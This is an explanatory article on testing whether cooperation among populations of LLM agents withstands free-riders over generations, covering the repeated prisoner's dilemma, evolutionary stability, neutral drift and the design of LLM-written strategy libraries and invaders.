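# Testing whether cooperation among AI agents withstands free-riders over generations

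## What it means for cooperation to resist free-riders

In game theory, cooperation means giving something up so that someone else gains. A free-rider benefits from other agents' cooperation without giving anything up itself. Where successful behaviour spreads and unsuccessful behaviour disappears, free-riders threaten cooperation because they may earn more than cooperators and so become more common. Biologists and economists have worked on this problem for about half a century. It now comes up for AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model (LLM) that act for a person or a firm. If operators copy the agents that do well and drop those that do badly, free-riders could replace cooperators without anybody intending it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives this as the reason to study long-run competition between strategies, warning that deployed agents might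 drift towards exploitation, whatever their initial objectives, if deceptive strategies keep winning.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and repeated

In a social dilemma, each agent does better by not cooperating, yet everyone does worse when nobody cooperates than when everybody does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his work on cooperation, and *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) kept them for LLM agents.

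When the game is played once, a player always earns more by defecting. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defectors also do better in a population where players meet at random. If a share x of the players defect, a cooperator earns 3(1 − x) on average and a defector earns 5 − 4x. The difference, 2 − x, is positive at every value of x, so defectors spread from any starting point and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1.

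Repetition changes the result because a player can respond to what its partner did. The best-known strategy for doing this is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The table gives the average payoff per round that each strategy on the left earns against each strategy along the top in a ten-round match.

| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | Always defect |
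|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1.4 | 1 |

A defector that meets Tit-for-Tat gets 5 points once and then 1 point nine times, for a total of 14, while its partner ends with 9. Two Tit-for-Tat players get 30 each. A strategy's place in the next generation depends on how its score compares with those of the other strategies in the population, not on whether it beats its partner. In a population made up almost entirely of Tit-for-Tat players, the defector therefore has to match 30.

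This depends on the players not knowing when the match ends. An agent that knows the tenth round is the last can cooperate nine times, defect once and collect 32. If everyone does that, the ninth round becomes the last in which anyone might cooperate, so the same reasoning favors defecting there, and so on back to the first round. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, make an uncertain ending a requirement for cooperation between rational players. Theorists usually model it with a fixed probability δ that another round follows, which gives 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Two Tit-for-Tat players then expect 3/(1 − δ) each, and an unconditional defector facing one of them expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The defector expects less than a Tit-for-Tat player would once δ exceeds 1/2, which corresponds to an average of more than two rounds.

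A slightly cleverer free-rider, which alternates between defecting and cooperating, is harder to deter. Against Tit-for-Tat it collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth more than steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3, meaning the game lasts fewer than three rounds on average. So even in this small game, whether cooperation holds depends on the free-rider's strategy.

### How a population of AI agents comes to evolve

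Evolution by selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that LLM agents will meet all three conditions. Agents vary because they run on different language models and under different prompts. They inherit behaviour when one model succeeds another or when one agent learns from another through text. Some variants spread more than others because users and developers favour the agents that do the job better.

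Vallinder and Hughes interpret a "generation" of agents in two ways. Users may notice that their agent is doing less well than other people's and switch, or a provider may change the prompt or backend of agents that underperform. Vallinder and Hughes concede that real switches don't all happen at the same time, so clean generations are an idealisation.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population, and a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's prompt took its place. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a market that charged for each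 token of output and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents lacked the information they would have needed to cut corners deliberately. Accuracy fell because the prompts that survived were terse ones, which led to wrong answers.

The experiment did not involve a cooperation game, so it is evidence only about the mechanism. In a third condition, which served as a control, Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random, with no payments. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs that change was not statistically significant, but they could not rule out a mutation bias, meaning that the model that rewrites the prompts tends to change them in one direction even without selection. Such a bias could also make a population of agents more or less cooperative.

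Experiments also differ in what new agents inherit. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, they inherit a reworded version of the parent's prompt. In Vallinder and Hughes's design, new agents write their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. Willis and colleagues make exact copies. Each agent inherits a whole set of strategies that an LLM wrote under one instruction (be aggressive, cooperative or neutral), and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. Exact copying removes mutation bias from the run, but it also rules out any strategy that was not there at the start.

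### Arising, persisting and resisting

"The agents cooperate" can mean three things. Cooperation *arises* if it becomes common in a population that started with little of it. It *persists* if a population that already has it keeps it while undisturbed. It *resists* free-riders if their share of the population shrinks after someone introduces a few.

The ten-round table shows how much these can differ. A population made up only of unconditional cooperators could persist for a thousand generations, because everyone earns 3 and selection has no differences to act on. But the first defector to arrive earns 5, and defectors take over. Tit-for-Tat players do resist a lone defector, who earns 1.4 against them while they earn 3 with one another. Yet a lone Tit-for-Tat player in a population of defectors earns 0.9 while they earn 1, so it can't spread. In a large population, Tit-for-Tat players must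 make up about 6% before their gains from meeting each other outweigh their losses to defectors. The most valuable kind of cooperation may therefore be robust once established and still fail to arise.

Published experiments on LLM agents mostly test the first claim, or something close to it. Vallinder and Hughes let agents write their own opening strategies and measured whether giving increased over ten generations. This tests whether cooperation arises, although, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, it cannot separate selection from mutation bias. Willis and colleagues started populations of twelve with four agents of each of three kinds, or with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also starts its three types at equal shares. These are contests between sizeable groups. None of them puts one free-rider among eleven cooperators, so resistance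 has to be worked out from the payoffs or tested separately.

How often a model cooperates in a single decision tells us even less about whether cooperation resists free-riders. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies Willis and colleagues' approach to newer models, explicitly distinguishes its subject, how types of strategy rise or collapse over generations, from individual choices at one moment.

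### Evolutionary stability

Biology has an exact version of the third claim. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973, to explain why animals of the same species so seldom fight to serious injury. (Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.) The usual modern statement is logically equivalent to theirs. Call the strategy that nearly everyone uses the resident, x*, and a rare alternative the invader, x′. Write W(a, b) for the payoff to an agent using a when its opponents use b. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give two conditions, which must hold for every possible invader:

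1. W(x′, x*) ≤ W(x*, x*)
2. If W(x′, x*) = W(x*, x*), then W(x′, x′) < W(x*, x′)

No invader does better against residents than residents do against each other. If an invader does equally well against residents, it must do worse against its own kind than residents do against the invader.

Most of the difficulty comes from the second condition. Suppose invaders make up a small share ε of the population. A resident earns (1 − ε)W(x*, x*) + εW(x*, x′), and an invader earns (1 − ε)W(x′, x*) + εW(x′, x′). When ε is small enough, the first terms determine who earns more unless they are equal. If they are equal, then to resist invasion a resident must earn strictly more than an invader does when each meets an invader.

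In the table, unconditional cooperation fails the first condition because defectors earn 5 against it, while it earns only 3 against itself. Tit-for-Tat passes against defectors but ties with unconditional cooperators at 3, so the second condition applies. They tie there too, since both earn 3 against an unconditional cooperator, so Tit-for-Tat is not evolutionarily stable. The only stable strategy of the three is always defect, so stability does not make a strategy desirable. Against defectors, Tit-for-Tat earns 0.9 and unconditional cooperation earns 0, while other defectors earn 1.

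The term also means little without a list of the invaders. Willis and colleagues call the aggressive strategies that ChatGPT-4o wrote under their plainest prompt evolutionarily stable, because those strategies earned 1.81 a round against one another, while cooperative and neutral ones earned 1.55 against them. This result covers only those three sets of strategies. By the same payoffs, the cooperative set also resists invasion by the aggressive set, since cooperative strategies earn 3.00 a round with one another and aggressive ones earn 2.09 against them. A population could therefore become either cooperative or aggressive, depending on its starting mix.

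García and van Veelen report that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable if any conceivable strategy can invade, because some other strategy always behaves identically as long as it meets only residents. For example, a suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's last move, behaves just like always defect in a population of defectors. If players sometimes cooperate or defect by accident, such strategies start to behave differently, and Leimar and McNamara note that stable strategies then exist. One much-discussed candidate is "win–stay, lose–shift", which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. For error-free play, theorists use a weaker standard, neutral stability, under which a rare invader may do as well as the residents but no better. Tit-for-Tat can meet this standard. All these definitions assume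 a very large population, so a dozen agents need a different calculation.

### Neutral drift and the second-order free-rider

When two strategies earn the same, their shares of the population still change by chance, because some agents happen to be copied and others don't. This is neutral drift, and it is fast in small populations. In Pilgrim and colleagues' random condition, no agent earned anything, yet after 25 rounds only 6.7 of the twenty founding prompts, on average, still had descendants, and the largest family made up 32% of the population.

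In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, drift can make cooperation collapse in two steps. First, an unconditional cooperator appears in a population of Tit-for-Tat players, by mutation or because somebody simplified a prompt. Everyone still cooperates and earns 3 per round, so selection doesn't act against the newcomer, and by luck its descendants may become a large part of the population. Then a defector arrives. It earns 5 per round from each unconditional cooperator and an average of 1.4 from each Tit-for-Tat player. With the ten-round payoffs, it earns more than the others once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. The defector could not have invaded the original population, and the agents' visible behaviour did not change as the population became vulnerable.

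Defectors also limit the spread of unconditional cooperators, because Tit-for-Tat scores 0.9 against a defector and an unconditional cooperator scores nothing. A population that has not met a free-rider for a long time may therefore be the easiest to invade. So a tester who introduces only defectors into a population of pure Tit-for-Tat will find resistance and miss the two-step route.

Cooperation can last many generations before it collapses. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) describes earlier simulations by Imhof and colleagues in which populations cycled from defection to Tit-for-Tat to unconditional cooperation and back, but spent nearly all their time close to Tit-for-Tat. García and van Veelen also found cycles, in populations of 512 and 1,024, and mention older work that ran for up to 90,000 generations. Ten generations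 of LLM agents without a collapse are therefore weak evidence that none will come.

The unconditional cooperator in this story is a second-order free-rider. It cooperates, but leaves it to others to refuse or punish those who don't. A first-order free-rider, such as an agent that always defects, takes the benefit of cooperation and gives nothing back. Vallinder and Hughes describe the same sequence for the Donor Game, in which agents decide whether to give to a stranger based on the stranger's reputation. Indiscriminate givers do as well as careful ones until they take over, and then the first-order free-riders return. In a group that shares a common good, second-order free-riders often shirk the duty to punish, which leaves the punisher directly worse off.

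When policing lowers a player's payoff, selection favours second-order free-riders, so they can spread without drift. Toupo and colleagues mention two reasons why Tit-for-Tat might have this disadvantage in the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-Tat players have to keep track of their partner's last move, while unconditional cooperators do not. And when players make mistakes, one accidental defection can set two Tit-for-Tat players retaliating against each other, while unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. In their model without mutation, even a small reduction in payoff from playing Tit-for-Tat is enough for defectors to take over eventually. With mutation, lasting cycles that include a good deal of cooperation become possible. LLM agents would face the first disadvantage too, because checking a partner's record uses output tokens, and Pilgrim and colleagues' token-priced market weeded out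 agents that produced a lot of output. Such a market might also weed out partner-checking, but this is a guess, since their agents had no partners to check.

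## Turning models and prompts into strategies that can be tested

Before introducing a free-rider, a tester has to choose how the agents will play. The tester can ask the language model for every move of every game, or ask it once for a complete strategy, turn that strategy into a short program and let the program play. The first method measures what the model does during a game, and the second measures how it would instruct a player beforehand. These can differ, so a result from one method may not hold for the other.

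### Asking for moves or asking for a strategy

Vallinder and Hughes combined written strategies with a model call for each donation in their Donor Game. Each new agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. The model reread it before every donation, along with the recipient's recent record, and worked out how to apply it. Twelve agents played twelve rounds, twice per generation, for ten generations, requiring about 1,500 model calls per run. In 2024, one run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

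With written strategies, the number of model calls doesn't grow with the number of rounds. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) paid $39.90 to generate 1,800 strategies with four Chinese models, or about two cents each. Sets of 75 strategies then played all-against-all tournaments with matches of 1,000 rounds, and each tournament was repeated 20 times. A single tournament takes 5.55 million moves. If each move required a model call, it would cost about $38,000 at the price per call of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude runs, or about $330 at the price of their Gemini runs.

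Price still affects which models get tested and how much reasoning they do. Zúñiga Bolívar had planned to include Kimi K2.6 but replaced it with Kimi K2.5 because K2.6 took 288 seconds and cost $0.14 per strategy, compared with 80 seconds and $0.004 for K2.5. For *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 9,216 strategies and kept the models at low reasoning effort to control costs. With more reasoning, the same models might write more effective free-riding strategies.

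The other common argument for written strategies is that models misread the history of a game. The evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. Against a program that always made the same move, GPT-4 responded correctly after about three rounds, while GPT-3 stayed close to chance. GPT-4 also improved against programs that looped through two or three moves. But no model did well against a program that copied the model's previous move. In one match, GPT-3.5 described its opponent's loop correctly but concluded that the opponent had no pattern.

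If a model doesn't detect that Tit-for-Tat is copying its moves, it can't link its partner's defections to its own, so it may defect often regardless of its prompt. How the prompt frames the task also matters. In another game from the same study, which had one best move, GPT-4 found that move in at most 10% of trials when prompted for it directly. It succeeded in 60% to 75% of trials when prompted to predict the opponent's move first, and in all trials when the prompt included the opponent's move.

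The evidence that models play unreliably move by move is old and comes from old models. Both papers by Willis's group and both of Zúñiga Bolívar's cite this one study for the claim. Vallinder and Hughes add only an informal remark that the models they tried could not use the full record of past play, which is one reason their agents saw a short extract. Models released in 2026 may read such records well, so the case for written strategies now rests more on cost and on being able to inspect them.

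Reading a strategy's code can show a tester how it might fail before any games are run. Willis, Zhao and colleagues print a strategy that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote when the prompt asked for a "benevolent" one, for a game in which players decide each round whether to contribute to a common fund. It contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. In a group of such players, if fewer than half contribute in any round, everyone stops contributing permanently.

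A strategy is harder to check when it is a sentence that the model reinterprets at each move. By the tenth generation, one of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents had a strategy with three percentage weights, a random adjustment and a bonus for the last 14% of rounds, although no agent knew how many rounds there were. We can't tell from the wording alone how consistently the model applied this strategy.

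Programs are worse at adapting, because they react to other players only in the ways the model wrote into them. In a test of free-riding, this hurts cooperators, which cannot improvise a defence against an unfamiliar free-rider, but it also helps them, because the free-rider cannot look for weaknesses beyond those it was written to exploit. Written strategies are still the better choice for long evolutionary tests, because the agents must play each other again after every change in the population. But if the agents of interest will choose each move live, the tester should also have the model play a sample of matches itself and compare its moves with the program's, which none of these studies did.

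### From a prompt to a library of programs

Willis and colleagues set up the procedure in 2025 that Zúñiga Bolívar later reused for newer models:

1. The tester describes the repeated prisoner's dilemma to a model and asks for a strategy with a certain disposition, which is the behaviour the prompt calls for: aggressive, cooperative or neutral.
2. The model describes a strategy in ordinary language.
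3. A language model translates the description into a Python function, which takes the history of the match and returns "cooperate" or "defect".
4. The tester checks that the function is safe to run and works.

Willis and colleagues repeated this until they had 25 working strategies for each disposition. A strategy library is a set of these strategies written by one model under one prompt and disposition. They made libraries with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

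How researchers handle broken code in the fourth step can affect which strategies end up in the library. Willis and colleagues repaired a bug by hand if the model's intention was clear, and otherwise asked for a new strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar generated new strategies until 25 ran without errors. If complicated strategies break more often, that method skews the library toward simpler ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues instead kept the strategy's description and had the model rewrite the code, so that no strategy was dropped for being hard to code. They also left errors in strategic logic in place as long as the program ran, because a user of that model would get the same errors.

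Each agent in Willis and colleagues' simulations has a disposition, and for each match it draws a strategy at random from that disposition's library of 25. They chose this to represent users who have a new strategy written for each encounter, and to prevent selection among the strategies within a library. The results therefore describe the typical aggressive strategy that a prompt produces, not the best one. If one of the 25 aggressive strategies were a very effective free-rider, aggressive agents would draw it only 4% of the time, and its success would raise the whole library's average instead of making that strategy more common. In a real market, people would probably copy that strategy, so a population that resists the average free-rider may still be vulnerable to the best one. A tester can check this by entering each strategy separately.

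Counting the strategies is also useful because it can reveal incomplete sets. The first version of *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reported results for two sets from Gemini 3.1 Pro that contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75 each (25 per disposition), because generation had stopped early. The corrected version uses complete sets. Its main conclusions are the same, but for one combination of model and prompt, the most common outcome changed from neutral to cooperative, which occurred in 40% of simulations.

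### Default, Self-Refine and Prose prompts

Willis and colleagues asked for strategies with each disposition in three ways. One was the Default prompt, which explains the game and requests a strategy. Another was the Self-Refine prompt, which starts the same way, then has the model criticize its strategy and rewrite it in response.

The Prose prompt first describes one of four situations with the same incentives as the prisoner's dilemma, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, without using the language of game theory. The model writes a general plan for that situation before it sees the rules of the game, then adapts the plan to them. This adds a translation step before the one into code, and the original intention can get lost in either step.

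The disguise did not work very well. Willis and colleagues observed that both models still produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies, as if they had identified the underlying game. They take this to suggest that agents will reason about real situations in the same way. They may be right, but their evidence is an impression from reading the strategies, and the last stage of the prompt explains the game openly. A cleaner test would examine the plans the models wrote before that stage. The Prose results do not show how an agent behaves when it has not realised that it faces a social dilemma.

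The choice of scenario can also determine which free-riders get written. In one early scenario, academic researchers chose whether to share findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so Willis and colleagues moved the scenario to commercial engineering, which solved the problem. This was a sensible way to get a full library of strategies, but it removed a real obstacle to free-riding from the test. Testers should report the refusal rate next to the results, because a model that refuses half of all requests for free-riders is different from one that always complies.

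Self-Refine usually makes aggressive strategies earn more relative to cooperative ones. A test that uses only the Default prompt may therefore include weaker free-riders than a user could get by asking the model to revise its work.

### Who translates the strategies into code

If each backend (the language model that an agent runs on) codes its own strategies, the test measures coding skill as well as disposition. Suppose a model describes a forgiving version of Tit-for-Tat but writes a function that never goes back to cooperating. The model will look harsh in the tournament, and the tester cannot tell from the scores that a coding error is the cause.

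In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar had each model code its own strategies, and gave this as one reason not to attribute the differences between providers to their training. In *Not a Monolith*, which followed in August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 wrote the strategies, and GPT-5.4 Mini coded all of them. Willis and colleagues had also used a single model, ChatGPT-4o, to code every strategy in the original 2025 study, including Claude's, although *Not a Monolith* presents its single coder as a departure from that study. The weakness in the 2025 design was that ChatGPT-4o was also one of the two models competing.

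A fixed converter removes differences in coding skill between the models under test, but its code may still be less accurate for models that write long or vague descriptions than for those that write short rules. To see how much the converter mattered, Zúñiga Bolívar picked 8 of the 75 strategies in each set at random, had DeepSeek V4 recode them, and ran the evolutionary simulations again. Each simulation starts with four agents of each disposition and continues until only one disposition is left. The table gives the percentages of 500 simulations that ended all aggressive, all cooperative and all neutral under the Default prompt.

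| Strategies written by | All coded by GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 of 75 recoded by DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 47 / 44 | 13 / 41 / 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 46 / 53 | 1 / 50 / 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 49 / 49 | 2 / 52 / 47 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 10 / 47 / 43 |

Across all twelve combinations of model and prompt, the aggressive share changed by at most four percentage points and was never the largest. Under the Default prompt, DeepSeek and GLM still ended up aggressive more often than Qwen and Kimi. But the cooperative and neutral outcomes switched order in five of the twelve combinations, and cooperation became the most common outcome in nine, up from six. A claim that one group of models is more "cooperative" than another because cooperative outcomes narrowly outnumber neutral ones in more of its combinations therefore depends on who wrote the code.

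Zúñiga Bolívar's claim that the aggression results are "converter-invariant" is too strong, because about nine-tenths of the code in each set stayed the same, so even a very different converter could have had only a limited effect. The preregistered plan was to check that the outcomes stayed within a sampling error of about 2.2 points. The average change was 2.8 points and the largest was 5.6, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as one to two standard errors. The largest change in aggression, from 9% to 13%, came when a DeepSeek model recoded strategies that a DeepSeek model had written, but with so many comparisons this may be chance. Recoding all the strategies would test the claim properly and, at these prices, would be affordable.

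Willis, Zhao and colleagues still had each model code its own strategies in 2026. They think that having the model describe a strategy in writing first reduces the confound, because it commits to the strategy before dealing with the details of programming. This approach suits a study of what happens when users let a model write and run their strategies, where the model's coding errors should count. For finding out which model is more disposed to cooperate, a fixed converter is better, and preferably two.

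### Checking that the prompts changed behaviour

A strategy written under an "aggressive" prompt is not necessarily aggressive. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* gives an example with older models, which were told to put the other player's income first when choosing between two ways of dividing money. GPT-3 picked the option that fit this instruction once in 30 choices, while GPT-4 picked it every time.

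The simplest check for written strategies is to play all of them against each other and record how often each disposition cooperates with each of the others. An overall average doesn't distinguish free-riding from retaliation. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments, Qwen3-Max's cooperative strategies cooperated in every round with each other and with neutral strategies, but in only 0.1% of rounds with aggressive ones. Its aggressive strategies never cooperated with anyone. The cooperative strategies would therefore look like free-riders to someone who saw them play only aggressive opponents.

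The same check can show that strategies with different labels behave almost identically. In Willis and colleagues' tournament, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. Against aggressive opponents, the cooperative strategies cooperated in 37% of rounds and the neutral ones in 42%. Which of the two takes over a population is then mostly luck, which explains why a few recoded strategies could change the winner in *Not a Monolith*. The aggressive strategies were clearly different, with cooperation rates of 26% to 30% against every kind of opponent. For some newer models even that gap is small, and their "aggressive" strategies cooperate with cooperators most of the time.

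A large library can also lack variety. Zúñiga Bolívar sorted the strategies in each library into ten bands by how often they cooperated. Under the Default prompt, all 25 of Qwen3-Max's strategies for a given disposition, such as aggressive, fell into the same band.

Cooperation rates describe a strategy's behaviour only against the opponents it faced. For example, Tit-for-Tat and a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever both cooperate exactly once in 1,000 rounds against an unconditional defector, and always with each other. They differ only when an opponent defects and then returns to cooperation. A tournament without such opponents can't show whether a population forgives mistakes.

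### Fingerprinting a strategy

Willis, Zhao and colleagues deal with this by running every strategy through every history it could meet in a small game with four players and seven rounds. The players are anonymous, so a strategy sees only how many of its three opponents cooperated in each past round. That number can be none, one, two or three, so there is one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third and 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461 across all seven rounds. Some strategies include random choices, so the researchers run each history 30 times and average the cooperation rate. The resulting list of 5,461 numbers between 0 and 1 is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint.

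Fingerprints make it possible to measure how far apart two dispositions are. Willis, Zhao and colleagues asked for Collective strategies, which put the group first, and Selfish ones, which put the agent first. They calculated

Δ = ‖x̄<sub>C</sub> − x̄<sub>S</sub>‖ / √tr(Σ)

where x̄<sub>C</sub> and x̄<sub>S</sub> are the average fingerprints of the two sets and Σ is the pooled covariance within them. A Δ of 1 means that the gap between the averages is as large as the typical distance of a strategy from the average of its own set. In the game with the common fund, Δ was 2.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.9 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In a game where players harvest a shared stock that regrows, it fell to 0.7 for Claude and 0.6 for Gemini, against 1.4 for GPT. A prompt can thus separate free-riders from cooperators well in one game and poorly in another, so the check is needed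 for each game.

The method gives every history equal weight, including those that would hardly ever occur. Three-quarters of the 5,461 numbers are for the last round, in which Selfish strategies almost always defect. In the common-fund game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last, yet their average fingerprint looked similar. Willis, Zhao and colleagues therefore also plot cooperation round by round. Their main experiments ran for 20 rounds with up to 256 players, where a strategy may behave in ways that never appear in a short game with four players. The method takes much less computation for two-player games, since seven rounds have only 127 possible histories.

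Fingerprints can also show whether a result depends on one word in the prompt. Willis, Zhao and colleagues used four alternative words for each disposition and generated the same number of strategies from each word. For Collective they used "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and for Selfish "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish". They measured whether the strategies from each word were closer to those from the other three words in its group or to those from the opposite group.

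Every word worked as intended except "collective" in the shared-stock game. In that game, all three models wrote "collective" strategies that were closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective strategies, narrowly for GPT-5.4 Mini and by a wide margin for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the researchers had used only that word, their supposed cooperators would have been closer to free-riders. Even with four words, these strategies make up a quarter of the Collective set, which probably explains some of the weak separation in that game.

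The rest of the prompt can also steer strategies. Willis, Zhao and colleagues told the models that every player would know the number of rounds, without giving the number, and asked them to specify what to do in the first and last rounds. The Selfish strategies' tendency to defect at the end makes sense in a game of known length, but asking about the last round also draws attention to the chance to defect then. Without testing a prompt that omits this question, there is no way to know how many of these strategies would have defected at the end anyway.

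## Choosing the free-riders to test against

Tit-for-Two-Tats is a version of Tit-for-Tat that retaliates only after two defections in a row. In a ten-round match against it, an unconditional defector averages 1.8 points per round, less than the 3 that Tit-for-Two-Tats players earn with each other. A free-rider that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points per round. A tester who tried only the unconditional defector would therefore wrongly conclude that the population is safe.

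Whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable depends on its most successful invader. If r is the resident strategy and I is the set of invaders that the tester tries, the test measures

W(r, r) − max W(i, r), with the maximum taken over every i in I.

Adding an invader to the set can lower this number but never raise it. One successful invader is enough to prove that cooperation is vulnerable. Passing the test shows only that cooperation withstood the invaders in the set, so testing against weak ones makes it look safer than it is.

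The main prisoner's dilemma studies use short lists of free-riders. For each population, Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar used only the 25 strategies that the residents' own model wrote when asked to be aggressive. They also averaged over those 25, whereas the formula uses only the best one.

### Free-riders that need no language model

Always Defect is the obvious first invader to test. It exposes unconditional cooperators, but almost any strategy that retaliates will withstand it. In a 1,000-round match against Tit-for-Tat, Always Defect averages only 1.004 points per round.

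If agents know when the match ends, a better free-rider plays Tit-for-Tat until the last round and then defects. Once everyone does that, an agent scores higher by defecting a round earlier, so the list should include a separate strategy for each round in which defection could start. In a 1,000-round match, defecting in the last round raises the free-rider's average score per round from 3 to 3.002, which is too little to show up in a simulation with twelve agents. A tester should therefore use matches about as long as the interactions the agents will really have.

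A free-rider may also leave any partner who stops cooperating and look for a new one. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, reviews Enquist and Leimar's model of a free-rider that does this and always defects. Their example sets the payoffs at 2 for exploiting a partner, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. If finding a partner takes as long as τ rounds of play, a Tit-for-Tat population resists this free-rider only when partnerships last more than 2τ/(τ − 1) rounds on average. This threshold is four rounds when a search takes two, and it approaches two rounds as searches get longer. If a search takes one round or less, no partnership is long enough.

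This free-rider may be the most realistic one for an open market, since software agents can presumably find new partners quickly. It can't appear in the tournaments of Willis and colleagues or Zúñiga Bolívar, where every pair has to finish its match.

### Asking a model to write one

A model's "aggressive" strategy may not free-ride, or may try to and gain nothing. The table shows what happened when aggressive strategies met cooperative ones from the same model, under the Default prompt and without noise. The Gemini and Claude results come from Zúñiga Bolívar's earlier tournaments, and the Chinese models' results come from the later ones.

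| Model | Aggressors cooperate | Cooperators cooperate in return | Aggressor's payoff | Cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 63% | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 30% | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 33% | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 37% | 2.10 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek's aggressors took much more than they gave. Gemini's aggressors cooperated in 63% of rounds with cooperators and 41% of rounds with each other, and received about as much cooperation as they gave. Qwen's aggressors in practice defected unconditionally, but over 1,000 rounds they finished about 5 points ahead of their partners, the value of a single unanswered defection.

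Gemini's aggressors are nevertheless the greater threat to a population of cooperators, because their 2.40 is much closer than Qwen's 1.00 to the 3.00 that cooperators earned among themselves in both cases. But a takeover by Gemini's aggressors would do less damage, since they earned 1.99 with each other, while Qwen's earned 1.00. "Aggressive strategies took over" can therefore mean that the group lost a third of its payoff or two-thirds of it.

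The payoffs also depend on the residents. Qwen's aggressors may have done badly because they were crude, or because Qwen's cooperators stopped cooperating with a defector almost at once. A tester needs opponents from outside the model to separate these explanations. Willis and colleagues ran a similar test, entering each disposition into 200 tournaments against eleven standard programs written by people, including Tit-for-Tat. The aggressive agents from both models did poorly. That suggests the models were bad at writing free-riders, although Willis and colleagues note that the same strategies might do better against other opponents.

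Models sometimes refuse to write a free-rider, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when asked for an aggressive strategy. Such refusals don't protect a population of cooperators, since a user could get a free-rider from another model or write it by hand. A tester should therefore get the missing free-rider from another source.

### Borrowing one from another model

A stronger or different model may write a free-rider that the residents' own model would not. A model's cooperators and aggressors come from the same training and probably share assumptions about how an opponent will behave. None of the populations above put one model's aggressors against another model's cooperators, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves this to future work in both papers.

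The gap would be easy to close because Zúñiga Bolívar has released the strategy libraries. Among the four Chinese models, each model's cooperators could play against the other three models' aggressors, which would give twelve new pairings per prompt without further model calls. DeepSeek's cooperators would be good to test first because they kept cooperating in 37% of rounds with aggressors who cooperated in only 28%. Qwen's unconditional defectors might earn much more than 1.00 from them.

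### Designing one for a known resident

When the resident is a program with limited memory, a tester can calculate the best possible invader. Suppose n rounds remain and the program is in state s, which covers whatever it remembers about the match. The most that an invader can still earn is

V(s, n) = max over a of [π(a, s) + V(s′, n − 1)],

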